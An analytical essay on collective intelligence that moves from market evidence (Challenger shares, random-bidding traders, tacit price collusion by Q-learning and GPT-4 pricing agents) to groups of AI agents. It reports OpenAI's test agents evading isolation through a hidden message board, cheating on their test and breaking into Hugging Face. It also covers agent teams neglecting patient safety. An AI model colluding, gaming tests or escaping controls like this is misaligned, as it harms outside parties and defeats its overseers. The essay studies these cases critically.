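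### The Challenger shares

At 11:39 a.m. on 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger exploded after launch. A presidential commission took until June to report that seals in a booster rocket had failed. *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market* (Maloney and Mulherin, 2003) showed that shares in Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had already fallen much further on the day of the explosion than shares in the other three main contractors.

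| Firm | Its part in the shuttle | Change by 12:36 p.m. | Change by 1 p.m. | Change over the day | Share of sales from NASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morton Thiokol | Booster rockets | −6.0% | −7.7% | −11.9% | 18% |
| Martin Marietta | External fuel tank | −8.1% | −6.7% | −3.3% | 11% |
| Lockheed | Ground support | −4.8% | −4.8% | −2.1% | 9% |
| Rockwell | Shuttle and main engines | −1.8% | −4.3% | −2.5% | 12% |

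Maloney and Mulherin suggest that traders had identified the firm at fault within minutes. Their evidence is that sell orders for Morton Thiokol overwhelmed the New York Stock Exchange, which halted trading in the shares at 11:52, while trading in the other three firms continued. But when Morton Thiokol next traded, at 12:36, Martin Marietta, which made the fuel tank, had lost more, so anyone judging by prices alone at that moment would have blamed the tank.

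Morton Thiokol also depended more on NASA than the others, so any delay to the shuttle would have hurt it more. Maloney and Mulherin calculate that this dependence would explain a fall of about 4.5%, well short of 12%. A contributor to Crooked Timber's *Crowds and market caps* (2005) adds that the firm was a small conglomerate that also made airbags, salt and chemicals, and that analysts thought its shares had fallen too far. Maloney and Mulherin estimate that the accident eventually cost the firm about $200 million, which is also what its shares lost that day. Most of this estimate is lost profit on contracts, at an assumed margin of 10%. A 5% margin would reduce the total to about $110 million.

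It is much less clear what the traders knew. On the morning of the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol had recommended postponing it because of the cold. If they or people they talked to sold shares, the price only reflected what a few informed traders knew. Maloney and Mulherin found no reported sales by the firm's insiders that day, but the law did not require engineers and junior managers to report their trades. Maloney and Mulherin admit they cannot tell who brought the information to the market. Traders may also have guessed that a rocket was the most likely source of an explosion.

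One correct result is weak evidence. Traders who picked one of the four firms to blame at random would have been right a quarter of the time, so the likelihood ratio against that rival explanation is at most 4. The ratio is lower if people mainly retell the cases in which share prices turned out to be right. Maloney and Mulherin mention an earlier study of airline crashes with similar findings, and a series of such cases is stronger evidence than one famous example.

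### Traders who bid at random

Researchers can test how much traders' intelligence contributes to a market by removing it. The economist Shyam Sunder did this almost by accident while teaching a course on program trading after the 1987 stock market crash. His students traded by hand, then wrote programs to trade for them and asked him to enter one of his own. In *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, Sunder (2022) recalls that he and his colleague Dan Gode wrote a program whose strategy took a single line of code.

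The market was a double auction, in which buyers could make bids and sellers could name asking prices at any time. Each of the six buyers had a private value for the goods, and each of the six sellers had a private cost. Sunder and Gode's sellers asked for a random price between their cost and $200, and their buyers bid a random amount between zero and their value. These "zero-intelligence" traders had no memory, did not learn and did not try to maximise their profit.

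Economists judge such a market by its allocative efficiency, which is the total gain from trade as a percentage of the largest gain possible. Suppose a seller's cost is 40, one buyer values the item at 100 and another values it at 60. Selling to the first buyer creates a gain of 60, while selling to the second creates a gain of 20, for an efficiency of 33%. The students' market and the market of random traders both had an efficiency of about 99%. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a mistake in their software and found many bugs, but none that changed the result. *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993) concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure, regardless of its traders' motivation or intelligence.

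The rules can achieve this because people who value something more can bid more for it, even if they choose their bids at random. In the example, one buyer bids anything up to 100 and the other anything up to 60, so the buyer with the higher value makes the higher bid 70% of the time. A rule that the highest bid wins is therefore enough to send most goods to the buyers who value them most.

The same rule limits how badly things can go. Suppose that an item costs nothing to make, one buyer values it at 1, and a huge crowd of others value it at *v*, which is less than 1. Someone in the crowd will bid almost *v*, so the first buyer wins only with a bid above *v*, which has a probability of 1 − *v*. Therefore

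expected efficiency = (1 − *v*) × 1 + *v* × *v* = 1 − *v* + *v*²

Efficiency is lowest, at 75%, when the crowd values the item half as much as the first buyer does (*v* = 1/2). It is higher when the crowd values the item much less, because the wrong person seldom wins, and when the crowd values it almost as much, because little is lost if the wrong person wins. Without any bidding, a random member of the crowd would almost certainly get the item, and efficiency could be close to zero. Sunder reports that letting sellers name prices too raises the minimum from 75% to 81%.

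Experiments with people also suggest that the rules matter. Gjerstad and Shachat recount in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* that when Edward Chamberlin let buyers and sellers meet at random and bargain in 1948, prices were volatile and the traders missed much of the possible gain. Vernon Smith replaced the private bargaining with a public double auction in 1962, and prices soon settled close to the level economic theory predicts.

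### Objections to the random traders

Gjerstad and Shachat argue that Gode and Sunder credited the market's rules with something that belongs to the traders, which is the random traders' refusal to trade at a loss. Gode and Sunder called this a budget constraint, but no exchange could enforce it, because the exchange would have to find out what each buyer privately thought the goods were worth and confiscate any money above that amount. The refusal takes a little good sense from the trader, and random traders without it did not reach efficient outcomes. Traders therefore need some intelligence to reach efficient outcomes under these rules, though very little.

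*Zero is Not Enough* (Cliff and Bruten, 1997) showed that random traders' average price can be far from the theoretical one when supply and demand have different shapes. Suppose many sellers each have a cost of 50, and only a few buyers value the goods at 150. Competition among the sellers should push the price down to 50, but random traders will make deals anywhere between 50 and 150, so their average price must be higher. Goods can still go to the right people at the wrong prices, so the result about efficiency largely stands. Cliff and Bruten's own traders also bid partly at random but had a simple ability to learn, and they behaved much more like people.

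Random traders' prices keep fluctuating even when the average is right. Gjerstad and Shachat found that the typical standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 for random traders, 1.70 for people, and 1.74 for traders that estimated from past offers which prices others would accept. Learning therefore seems to explain why prices settle, though quite simple learning is enough.

The result also depends on a rule that few people had noticed. In Gode and Sunder's market, every completed trade cancelled all outstanding offers, so traders kept getting new chances to make a random bid. *Allocative efficiency and traders' protection under zero intelligence behavior* (LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari, 2008) compared this rule with one under which offers stayed in place and each trader made only one. Average efficiency was 91% with cancellation and 50% without it. This limits Gode and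 Sunder's result but is also good evidence for their view that rules matter, because the traders were equally mindless in both cases.

Random traders are a good rival explanation for efficient trading when everyone already knows what the goods are worth to them. They do not explain how Plott and Sunder's traders combined their clues, because that requires someone to learn from other people's bids.

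### Why rational traders need not add up to one

Two people with perfectly consistent preferences can together make choices that no consistent person would make. A market therefore doesn't always have what economists call a representative agent, a single imaginary person whose choices stand for everyone's. This concept is a more precise version of the common description of a market as wanting something, such as efficiency or growth. When a representative agent does exist, an observer can predict the market by working out what that person wants.

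Suppose Dora and Emil have $12 each to spend on bread and wine. Dora always buys six bottles of wine first and spends the rest on bread. Emil always buys six loaves first and spends the rest on wine.

| Prices | Dora buys | Emil buys | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread $1, wine $2 | 0 loaves, 6 bottles | 6 loaves, 3 bottles | 6 loaves, 9 bottles |
| Bread $2, wine $1 | 3 loaves, 6 bottles | 6 loaves, 0 bottles | 9 loaves, 6 bottles |

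When bread is cheap, the pair spend $24 on 6 loaves and 9 bottles. They could have bought 9 loaves and 6 bottles for $21, so a single shopper who made this choice would seem to prefer the basket with more wine. When wine is cheap, they spend $24 on 9 loaves and 6 bottles, although the basket with more wine now costs only $21. A single shopper who made both choices would have to prefer each basket to the other.

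In the 1970s, the economists Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved a much more general result. Even if every person in an economy is rational, their total demand can respond to prices in almost any way, with a few basic restrictions, such as that the value of what people buy must match the value of what they sell. Individual rationality therefore hardly guarantees that the economy as a whole will behave rationally. Alan Kirman added in 1992 that even when a representative agent does match everyone's total purchases, it can prefer one of two policies when every real person prefers the other, so its apparent goals can be a poor guide to what people want.

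These results leave open the possibility that some markets behave like one agent. If everyone would divide an extra dollar between bread and wine in the same way, their combined demand does behave like a single consumer's. A judge therefore has to test the market in question. High efficiency alone would not show that the market pursues efficiency, because a market that did should find another way to achieve it when the usual way fails. The random traders' market found no other way when its outstanding offers stopped being cancelled, and its efficiency recovered only after the experimenters changed the rules.

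There is a much stronger case for saying that a firm has goals of its own than for saying so of the market in which its shares trade, because a firm has procedures for deciding. Two years after the Challenger disaster, Morton Thiokol withdrew from bidding for a $1.5 billion contract to build the next generation of boosters, and it later split itself into two companies. Its managers could compare results with aims, choose a new course and hold employees to it, but nobody decided that its shares should fall by 12%. Such procedures don't guarantee good decisions, since the launch went ahead even though the firm's own engineers had warned against it.

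### Sellers that keep prices high without agreeing to

The best candidate for a goal in a market is the high prices that a small group of sellers maintains. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes "autonomous algorithmic collusion" as pricing programs reaching prices above the competitive level although no one designed them to collude. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and three colleagues showed that this could happen with Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which action brings the most reward in each situation. Their programs competed repeatedly in a simulated market and learned to charge high prices without communicating.

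Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, used the same market, so its numbers are useful for both experiments. In the simplest version, two sellers each pay $1 for every unit they sell. If a seller charges *p* and its rival charges *r*, the seller's sales in one round are

units sold = 100 × e^(4(2 − *p*)) ÷ (e^(4(2 − *p*)) + e^(4(2 − *r*)) + 1)

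This formula gives the following profits.

| What happens in the round | Seller's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price, $1.47 | $22 | $22 |
| Both charge what a single owner of both firms would, $1.92 | $34 | $34 |
| The seller cuts its price to $1.66 while the rival stays at $1.92 | $41 | $20 |

A price cut is therefore profitable if the rival doesn't respond. But if both sellers then charge the competitive price for even one round, the seller that cut its price makes $41 + $22 = $63 over the two rounds, less than the $68 it would have made by leaving its price alone.

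#### Forcing one seller to cut its price

High prices alone do not show that pricing programs are coordinating, because the programs may have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. Calvano and his colleagues therefore waited for prices to settle, forced one program to cut its price for a single round, and then let it choose freely again.

The rival responded to the cut by lowering its own price, and both programs then gradually returned to their earlier high prices. The rival's response shows that each program's price depended on the other's behaviour. If the rival had ignored the cut, nothing would have been deterring either program from undercutting. If both prices had then stayed low, the high prices would have been an accident that one disturbance could end, but the pair restored them, which is the kind of persistence one expects from a goal.

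The rival explanation is that each program pursued only its own long-term profit. Punishing a price cut and then returning to high prices makes sense for a selfish seller if the other seller does the same. To separate the two explanations, a judge needs a situation in which the individual seller's interests conflict with the pair's. The judge could tell both sellers that the next round is the last. A selfish seller will cut its price, since nobody can punish it later. Two sellers that acted as one agent would not, because a cut reduces their joint profit from $68 to $61. The judge could also make one seller's goods much cheaper to produce. A single owner would shift most customers to that seller, but an independent rival would have no reason to give up its customers.

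#### Language models as sellers

Q-learning programs needed such long training that many people doubted whether firms would use them. Fish and colleagues avoided this problem by using GPT-4, a language model that could set sensible prices from the start. Two agents set prices for 300 rounds. They saw past prices and their own sales and profits, and left notes for themselves, but could not communicate with each other. Their instructions did not mention collusion or that the competitor was a computer.

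Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. Both sets told the agents to put long-term profit first, but one repeated the point while the other added that a lower price usually sells more. Prices rose above the competitive level with both sets, but were much higher when the instructions only stressed profit, and sometimes exceeded even the price a single owner would charge. The researchers report that the main findings also hold for the newer GPT-5.2. In a related experiment in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of several products to sell and divided the market between themselves.

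To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues went back to an earlier round, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had the agent choose a price again. On average, the price rose by about 5% of the markup over cost that a single owner would charge. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. So the agents' notes about avoiding a price war helped keep prices high.

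The evidence that the agents punished each other's price cuts is weaker. When one agent's price was 10 cents lower, the other's next price was about 1 cent lower under the instructions that stressed profit and about 0.2 cents lower under the other set. If a rival responded that mildly to the 26-cent cut in the table, the cut would still be profitable. These averages come mostly from ordinary price movements, so they may understate the response to a large cut. Forcing a large cut would be a better test. Two copies of one model, both wary of price wars, could produce much of this result without a shared aim. Agents that can talk to each other may coordinate more. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 Andon Labs experiment in which language models colluded using ways to communicate besides price.

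### How the four claims fare

Markets allocate goods very well when buyers and sellers know their own values and costs. Someone who knew all those figures could do slightly better by matching the buyers who value the goods most with the sellers whose costs are lowest, but an auction gets close without anyone collecting the figures, as Hayek said a market could. The evidence that prices combine scattered clues about an uncertain fact is much weaker, because the result depends on the type of security traded and has not replicated well.

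The claim about structure is also well supported. With equally mindless traders, changing one rule raised efficiency from 50% to 91%, and forcing one program to cut its price changed what the other did. In most markets, though, people designed some of this structure, so a judge should distinguish between the pattern that emerged in prices and the auction rules that someone wrote.

There is no good evidence that markets in general have goals. The closest case is two sellers that punish a price cut and then return to high prices, but so far the sellers' separate goals explain this just as well. The evidence that firms have goals is much stronger.

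Markets do not appear to understand anything, even in the functional sense. The fall in Morton Thiokol's shares contained no information about seals, and nobody could have learned from it whether the shuttle would have survived a launch on a warmer day. An exchange could list a security that paid out only if a warm-weather launch succeeded, and its price would be a kind of answer. But a person would have to think of the question and write the contract, and the traders would have to do the reasoning.

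## Judging groups of AI agents

Unlike a market, which leaves a record of prices, a group of AI agents can leave thousands of pages of text in which its members assign each other work, argue, and call themselves a collective. The text makes it much easier to trace who did what, but it also makes it tempting to accept the agents' description of the group, even though agents that were merely imitating human teams would write much the same things.

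Recent claims about groups of AI agents come from four cases. In one experiment, language models settled on a shared name that nobody had chosen for them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing organised themselves on a large scale. Two studies from autumn 2026 found that teams of agents often did worse than a single agent. Researchers at Google DeepMind have forecast that general intelligence may first arise in a network of agents. The table gives a verdict on each claim.

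| Case | Performance | Structure | Goals | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models that agree on a name | Good, at something one agent could settle alone | Strong evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| OpenAI's agents in July 2026 | Probably beyond a lone agent at some steps, but nobody has compared them on an equal budget | Strong evidence | The best candidate so far, though the members' own aims may explain it | Weak evidence, and one large uncorrected error |
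| Teams compared with one agent | Often worse | Strong evidence | No evidence of a goal belonging to the team | Little, since teams left known facts unused |
| The forecast network | Not yet shown | Present in small groups | The proposed signs would not reveal them | The proposed signs would not reveal it |

### A name that nobody chose

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of a language model play a naming game. In each round, a program picked two agents at random and prompted each to choose one of ten letters. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points, and otherwise both lost 50. Each agent could see its last five rounds, including its partners' choices. It was instructed to maximise its own points and was not told that it belonged to a larger population.

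Every group settled on a single letter. Three of the four models did so at about the same speed, and the oldest, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of 200 also reached agreement, about as quickly as groups of 24 after adjusting for group size.

Agreement among copies of the same model can be very weak evidence of emergent intelligence. In a game where agents could choose any of the 26 letters, groups always settled on A, because single agents overwhelmingly picked A before interacting with other agents. In a ten-letter game without A, single agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 2 showed no significant preference in their first choice, yet their groups still favoured some letters over others.

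Ashery and colleagues traced this bias in a game with two letters, Q and M. With an empty memory, Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time in 10,000 trials, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. After one round, an agent almost always kept a letter that had matched and dropped one that had not, and the choices were still balanced. The bias appeared in the third round. An agent that had failed twice, and whose latest partner had chosen M, switched to M 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it switched to Q only 45% of the time. Averaged over the eight most likely histories, the chance of choosing M was now 56%. Agents then met M more often in successful rounds, which strengthened the preference until the whole group used M.

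This is a good example of weak emergence, because the group's bias follows from rules that researchers can state and simulate. But individual agents can have the bias too. An agent starts without it but has it after two failures, which an experimenter can measure by giving one agent an invented history. Testing a model only on its first answer can therefore miss a bias that matters later.

The agents need little intelligence to reach agreement. A mathematical model in which agents only remember names and guess reproduces how agreement spreads through the group. One agent choosing for everybody would also have produced agreement immediately.

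A convention can look like a goal because the group keeps to it. Ashery and colleagues tested how firmly groups do so by starting them on one letter and adding agents that always used the other. The share of such agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% with Llama 3 to 67% with Llama 2. Groups running on Llama 3.1 abandoned their less favoured letter without any pressure. Ashery and colleagues describe the favoured letter as having a larger and deeper "basin of attraction". Like a marble in a bowl, the group stays where it is until something pushes it far enough, and then it settles somewhere else.

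The only identifiable goal is each agent's goal of earning points. An experimenter could test this by changing the rules halfway through so that agents earned points for choosing different letters. The convention should collapse if the agents are only pursuing points, whereas a group with the goal of sharing a name would keep it even if its agents earned fewer points.

### How OpenAI's agents organised themselves

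In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Together they cheated on the test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The best account of how they worked together is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two people from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the records.

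About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agent that started the board later passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer became a key coordinator and sent roughly 10% of all assignments while it was active. Its share started nearer 20% and fell to about 5% as other coordinators took over. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had at some point received work that began with this coordinator.

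The agents also developed rules for sharing resources, using words such as HOLD and VETO. In one case, a shared file disappeared and the agent responsible for it stopped answering. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only one agent could write there. It looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The missing agent later came back and thanked it. The rules did not always work. Another agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and then went ahead, and some agents complained that others had ignored a HOLD.

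METR classed about 37,000 messages as sharing information or ideas and only about 3,800 as coordination, so most messages were not orders. Two agents seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently. The first never received a message, but the second started a practice that spread.

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could only help others. One reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." Others were less willing. One agent had proposed one such type of experiment but cancelled its own version because it judged it too risky for its task.

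At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at once, and all eleven of the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early that day. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that some outside process ended their runs. Activity fell sharply, but this can't serve as a test of removing a group's coordinator, because ordinary members stopped at the same time and the attack had already failed to produce the information the agents wanted. The earlier handovers are better evidence of persistence, since the work continued as its leading members changed.

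#### What the group achieved and understood

METR judges that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long run. Some experiments were impossible for a lone agent because they ended the run of the agent that carried them out, so only other agents could use the results. That satisfies part of the strict definition of collective intelligence. But METR also notes that the difficulty of the other milestones is hard to judge, and that much of the coordination may have distracted the agents from their goals. By 13 July the agents had not found the general method of cheating they were looking for. Nobody has given one agent the group's total budget and compared the results.

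The evidence of group understanding is mixed. Some agents blamed unexplained restarts on a shortage of memory, but the group dropped the idea after others reported restarts without one. Later, one agent predicted when the next restarts would come, and others rejected the prediction after it failed. These corrections combined observations from several agents, as one would hope to see in a group that understood something. But the group's largest projects rested on a false belief about how OpenAI would score the test, and the agents do not appear to have discovered this. Also, a single coordinator that had read the reports could probably have explained most of what the group knew.

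### A civilisation or a security failure?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the Hugging Face hack as the rise and fall of three AI "civilizations", and compared two coordinators to Philip of Macedon and Alexander the Great. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, the agents formed a "swarm" that "built an organization". Ananthaswamy (2026), in *Minsky’s Society of Mind & The OpenAI — Hugging Face Hack*, recalled Marvin Minsky's theory that a mind consists of many small processes, none of which needs any thought. Each of OpenAI's agents could already reason and plan, so the theory fits them less well than it fits ants.

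Hurley (2026), in *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI*, reports that the neuroscientist Anil Seth called Patel's account "dangerously misleading". Two of his reasons, given in Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*, are that such language could distract people from OpenAI's lax precautions and could persuade them that the agents are conscious and deserve legal rights. In AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says that basic engineering could have prevented the incident and that ascribing "autonomy or intent" to the models lets OpenAI escape responsibility.

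Seth and Khlaaf are right in their main points, that nothing in the records shows the agents felt anything and that a company is responsible for the security of its own tests. But neither point settles whether the group had structure or a goal in the functional sense. Ants that get into a badly sealed kitchen are still an organised colony. An AI-assisted essay in the newsletter Contraptions makes this argument and proposes repeating the experiment with the security faults repaired and a safe message board provided. By its reasoning, if the agents organised themselves again, bad security would explain the original escape but not the swarm.

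Patel replied that we can't make sense of the behaviour without words such as intention and collaboration. Goedecke, in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, similarly argues that we can predict what AIs do much better if we treat them as human-like. This is Dennett's intentional stance, and it works well for the individual agents, which wrote down plans and usually followed them. That doesn't show that we need the stance for the group. Calling the group a "civilization" would be justified if it let us predict something that we couldn't predict by describing it as "hundreds of capable agents with similar tasks and a shared message board", but nobody in this dispute has named such a prediction.

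### What else could explain the coordination

The agents shared an objective. Their tasks were separate but of the same kind, and many were impossible to complete honestly, so a general method of cheating would have helped all of them. METR analyzed 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment and found that 97 wanted to learn about the scoring or gain access to it, which served their own tasks. Only 21 gave helping peers or the group as a reason. An agent could have more than one reason.

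Many of the agents that risked their tasks already expected to fail, so their choices are weaker evidence against this explanation than they seem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has a 2% chance of passing and can give it up to raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. It would lose 0.02 expected passes and the others would gain 3 in total, so it would accept if it valued another agent's success at even 1% of its own. An agent with a 90% chance of passing would have to value the others' success at 30% of its own, so its sacrifice would be much better evidence of devotion to the group. METR describes one agent that gave up a very large remaining budget, but that agent had also concluded that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero".

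Agents may also have helped others in the hope of receiving help, as a reader suggested in reply to *When Models Identify as a Swarm*. That post argues that the agents' description of themselves as a swarm could have spread through the messages and made them more willing to defer. METR saw few explicit trades and no free-riding. This is evidence against cooperation based on bargaining, but an agent can expect favours in return without bargaining for them.

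About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased model. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) shows how strongly copies can tend to make the same choice. In each group, nine agents each decided where to send a request, and the group could complete all eight jobs only if at least six requests went to A and at least two to B. When all nine agents running on the model Sol saw the same number in their instructions, 17 of 24 groups sent every request to A and completed six jobs. The other seven groups sent almost none there and completed between two and four. When each agent in a group saw a different number, the total sent to A was almost the same (158 of 216 requests, compared with 160). But requests to A and B were now mixed within groups, and nine groups completed all eight jobs.

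Similarity between the agents could therefore explain why hundreds of OpenAI's agents rushed to the same project within hours, and perhaps why they easily understood each other's terse messages. It explains the division of labour less well, because copies that merely reacted alike would have duplicated each other's work, which the coordinators were trying to prevent.

Some of the agents' organisation may have come from their training. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, but METR did not investigate this. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, adds in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that, according to OpenAI, agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May. If training rewarded this, it partly produced the agents' willingness to cooperate, though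 their particular roles and rules could still have emerged in July.

Finally, the investigators may have overestimated how coordinated the agents were. The records were so long that the investigators relied on AI analysts to read them. These analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the models involved in the incident. METR warns that they made mistakes, often adopted the outlook of whichever agent they were reading about, and may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the activity was. These problems cast more doubt on the anecdotes and the estimates of who assigned work to whom than on the number of messages or the time when many agents stopped.

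Experiments with harmless tasks could separate these explanations.

| Explanation | Change to make | Expected result if it is right | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared objective | Once a joint project is under way, tell some members privately that they have already passed | They leave the project | They carry on |
| Helping those with nothing to lose | Ask members with good prospects to risk their tasks for the group | Nearly all refuse | Many accept |
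| Hope of favours in return | Tell members that nobody will be able to repay them | Helping stops | Helping continues |
| Copies reacting alike | Let the agents read the same news but not each other's messages | They form the same projects and roles | They duplicate work and form no roles |
| Training to collaborate | Use a version of the model without that training | No organisation forms | Similar organisation forms |
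| AI analysts' exaggeration | Give the analysts a false record that mixes messages from unconnected groups | They report as much coordination as before | They report much less |

Contraptions adds a useful variation in which agents exchange the same facts without words such as "peer" and "collective". If they organised themselves just as well, they would not have needed that vocabulary to do so. Stopping only the coordinators while the other agents keep running would complete the test that the events of 12 July spoiled.

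For now, the incident is stronger evidence of organisation than of a collective agent. Hundreds of agents changed projects when the attack began to look promising, so their joint behaviour did respond to expected results. A single agent with a goal would behave this way, but so would hundreds of agents that read the same board and were each trying to pass a test.

### When the team does worse than one agent

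A group can behave differently from its members without being more intelligent than they are. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked a single agent and a team of nine to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team's manager divided the work among eight programmers, who could not message one another. All nine ran on the same model as the single agent.

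The instructions set two goals that were impossible to meet together. The program should catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Among the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Even if it treated nobody else, the average would be

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445

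A program that kept to the budget could treat only 14 patients and would miss at least half the cases.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's programs had a detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model on another task, so greater ability doesn't reliably widen or narrow it. Missing more cases also saved money, so these teams didn't simply fail, but the balance they struck was much more dangerous.

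The transcripts suggest that the team's results came from diffusion of responsibility, though an observer who saw only the results might conclude that the team had acquired a goal of cutting costs that no member had. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program for harm, and when they noticed a problem outside their own part, they were more likely to ignore it, excuse it or leave it to someone else. Group chats and reviews of one another's work did not reliably help. The most effective remedy was to have the manager write a safety document and give one programmer responsibility for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any file. If the team had been trying to cut costs, its other members should have looked for ways around that programmer, but the team's results returned to the range of a single agent.

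*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each served a different person. In one setting, researchers' agents shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single coordinator serving everyone achieved 64% of the best possible value with Claude Opus 5 and 32% with Claude Sonnet 5. Teams with one agent per researcher achieved 30% and 12%, or 7% and 2% when the agents could not communicate. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

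In another setting, four agents needed approval for their software changes before a deadline that not all of the changes could meet. The teams achieved about 80% of the best possible value, and the coordinators achieved over 90%. The coordinators almost always handled the most valuable changes first, while the teams put the more valuable change first in at most half of the pairs. Telling Opus 5 agents the right order closed the gap, even without a leader.

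A simulated clinic gives the clearest evidence about understanding. Each caller had an agent, and the facts showing that a patient was urgent arrived over several calls. Opus 5 teams dealt successfully with 70% of these patients, compared with 85% for a coordinator that heard every call. In 80% of the cases where a team failed to get the patient an appointment in time, some agent had all the relevant facts by the end. Communication could also make results worse. On the runs that both kinds of Opus 5 team completed, agents that could not message each other succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 70% for those that could.

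Better instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success across all the clinic scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%, while the coordinator scored 84.3%. That would show an advantage for teams only if the coordinator had received equally good instructions. The coordinator also has an advantage because it sees everybody's requests at once. The comparison is therefore fair for deciding whether to use one agent or many, but it doesn't isolate how well the teams reasoned with what they knew.

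All these groups have structure in the sense that matters for the second claim. Changing who is responsible, who can talk to whom or how many members there are changes the result, even with the same model. Such structure is not evidence of intelligence, and neither is the synergy in Riedl's guessing game.

### A forecast of general intelligence in a network

If groups so often waste their members' abilities, a forecast that they will become generally intelligent before any single agent does needs a good argument. *Distributional AGI Safety* gives an economic one. Businesses often choose a cheap specialised agent over an expensive general one, and common communication standards make it easier for specialised agents to find and hire each other. One agent might gather market news, another extract figures from company filings, a third analyse trends and a fourth combine the results into a report.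 Enough of these connections could produce general ability. This might happen gradually, or suddenly when someone introduces a better way of distributing work.

According to the forecast, the main sign to look for is a network that regularly solves tasks none of its members can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general intelligence. Observers could also track the hardest tasks that groups can do, how often new combinations of agents produce new abilities, and whether stable clusters of closely connected agents form.

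The main sign is good because it excludes a network that merely sends each task to the right specialist. Suppose there are ten fields with ten tasks each, and each field has one specialist that can solve nine of the tasks in that field and none elsewhere. Each specialist solves 9 of the 100 tasks, while a network that always picks the right specialist solves 90. That is a large and useful gain in breadth, but each of those tasks could have been solved by a single member. To meet the forecast's condition, the network would also have to solve, in most of the ten fields, tasks that no specialist can solve alone.

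A task that no agent can do alone may still be within reach of a single agent with more tools. In the example of the financial report, the four agents have different tools, so none can write the report by itself, but one agent with all four sets of tools might write it easily. Convincing evidence would therefore show that, on tasks chosen in advance from many fields, the network beats its best member even when that member has every tool, all the information and the same total budget. The advantage should last as members come and go, without people choosing the objectives or rescuing failed attempts. *Distributional AGI Safety* allows human specialists to do narrow jobs, but says the network would then qualify only in a weaker sense.

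Clusters of closely connected agents are much weaker evidence, because ordinary trade would produce them, and so would spam like that on Moltbook. New abilities are also ambiguous if the individual agents are improving at the same time, because a network of better agents will do more even if its organisation contributes nothing.

Present groups of AI agents fall well short. OpenAI's agents in July may have achieved things together that none could have achieved alone, but they worked in one narrow field and were nearly all copies of each other rather than specialists with complementary skills. Paliskara and colleagues mention a more promising example, in which many agents worked together to produce OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. For this to count towards the forecast, the result would need to be compared with what one agent could do using the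 same computing power, and there would need to be similar successes in many other fields.

The forecast could also fail if single agents become general first. *Distributional AGI Safety*, published in December 2025, cited evidence that most models could not handle software tasks that take a person three hours. Single agents now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Faster improvement in single agents leaves less time for a network of limited agents to become general before they do.

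Solving every task on the list would confirm only a claim about the network's performance, because a network could do this for its customers without pursuing any goal of its own. Finding out whether it has such a goal would require a different test, such as paying the members to stop and seeing whether the network recruited replacements.
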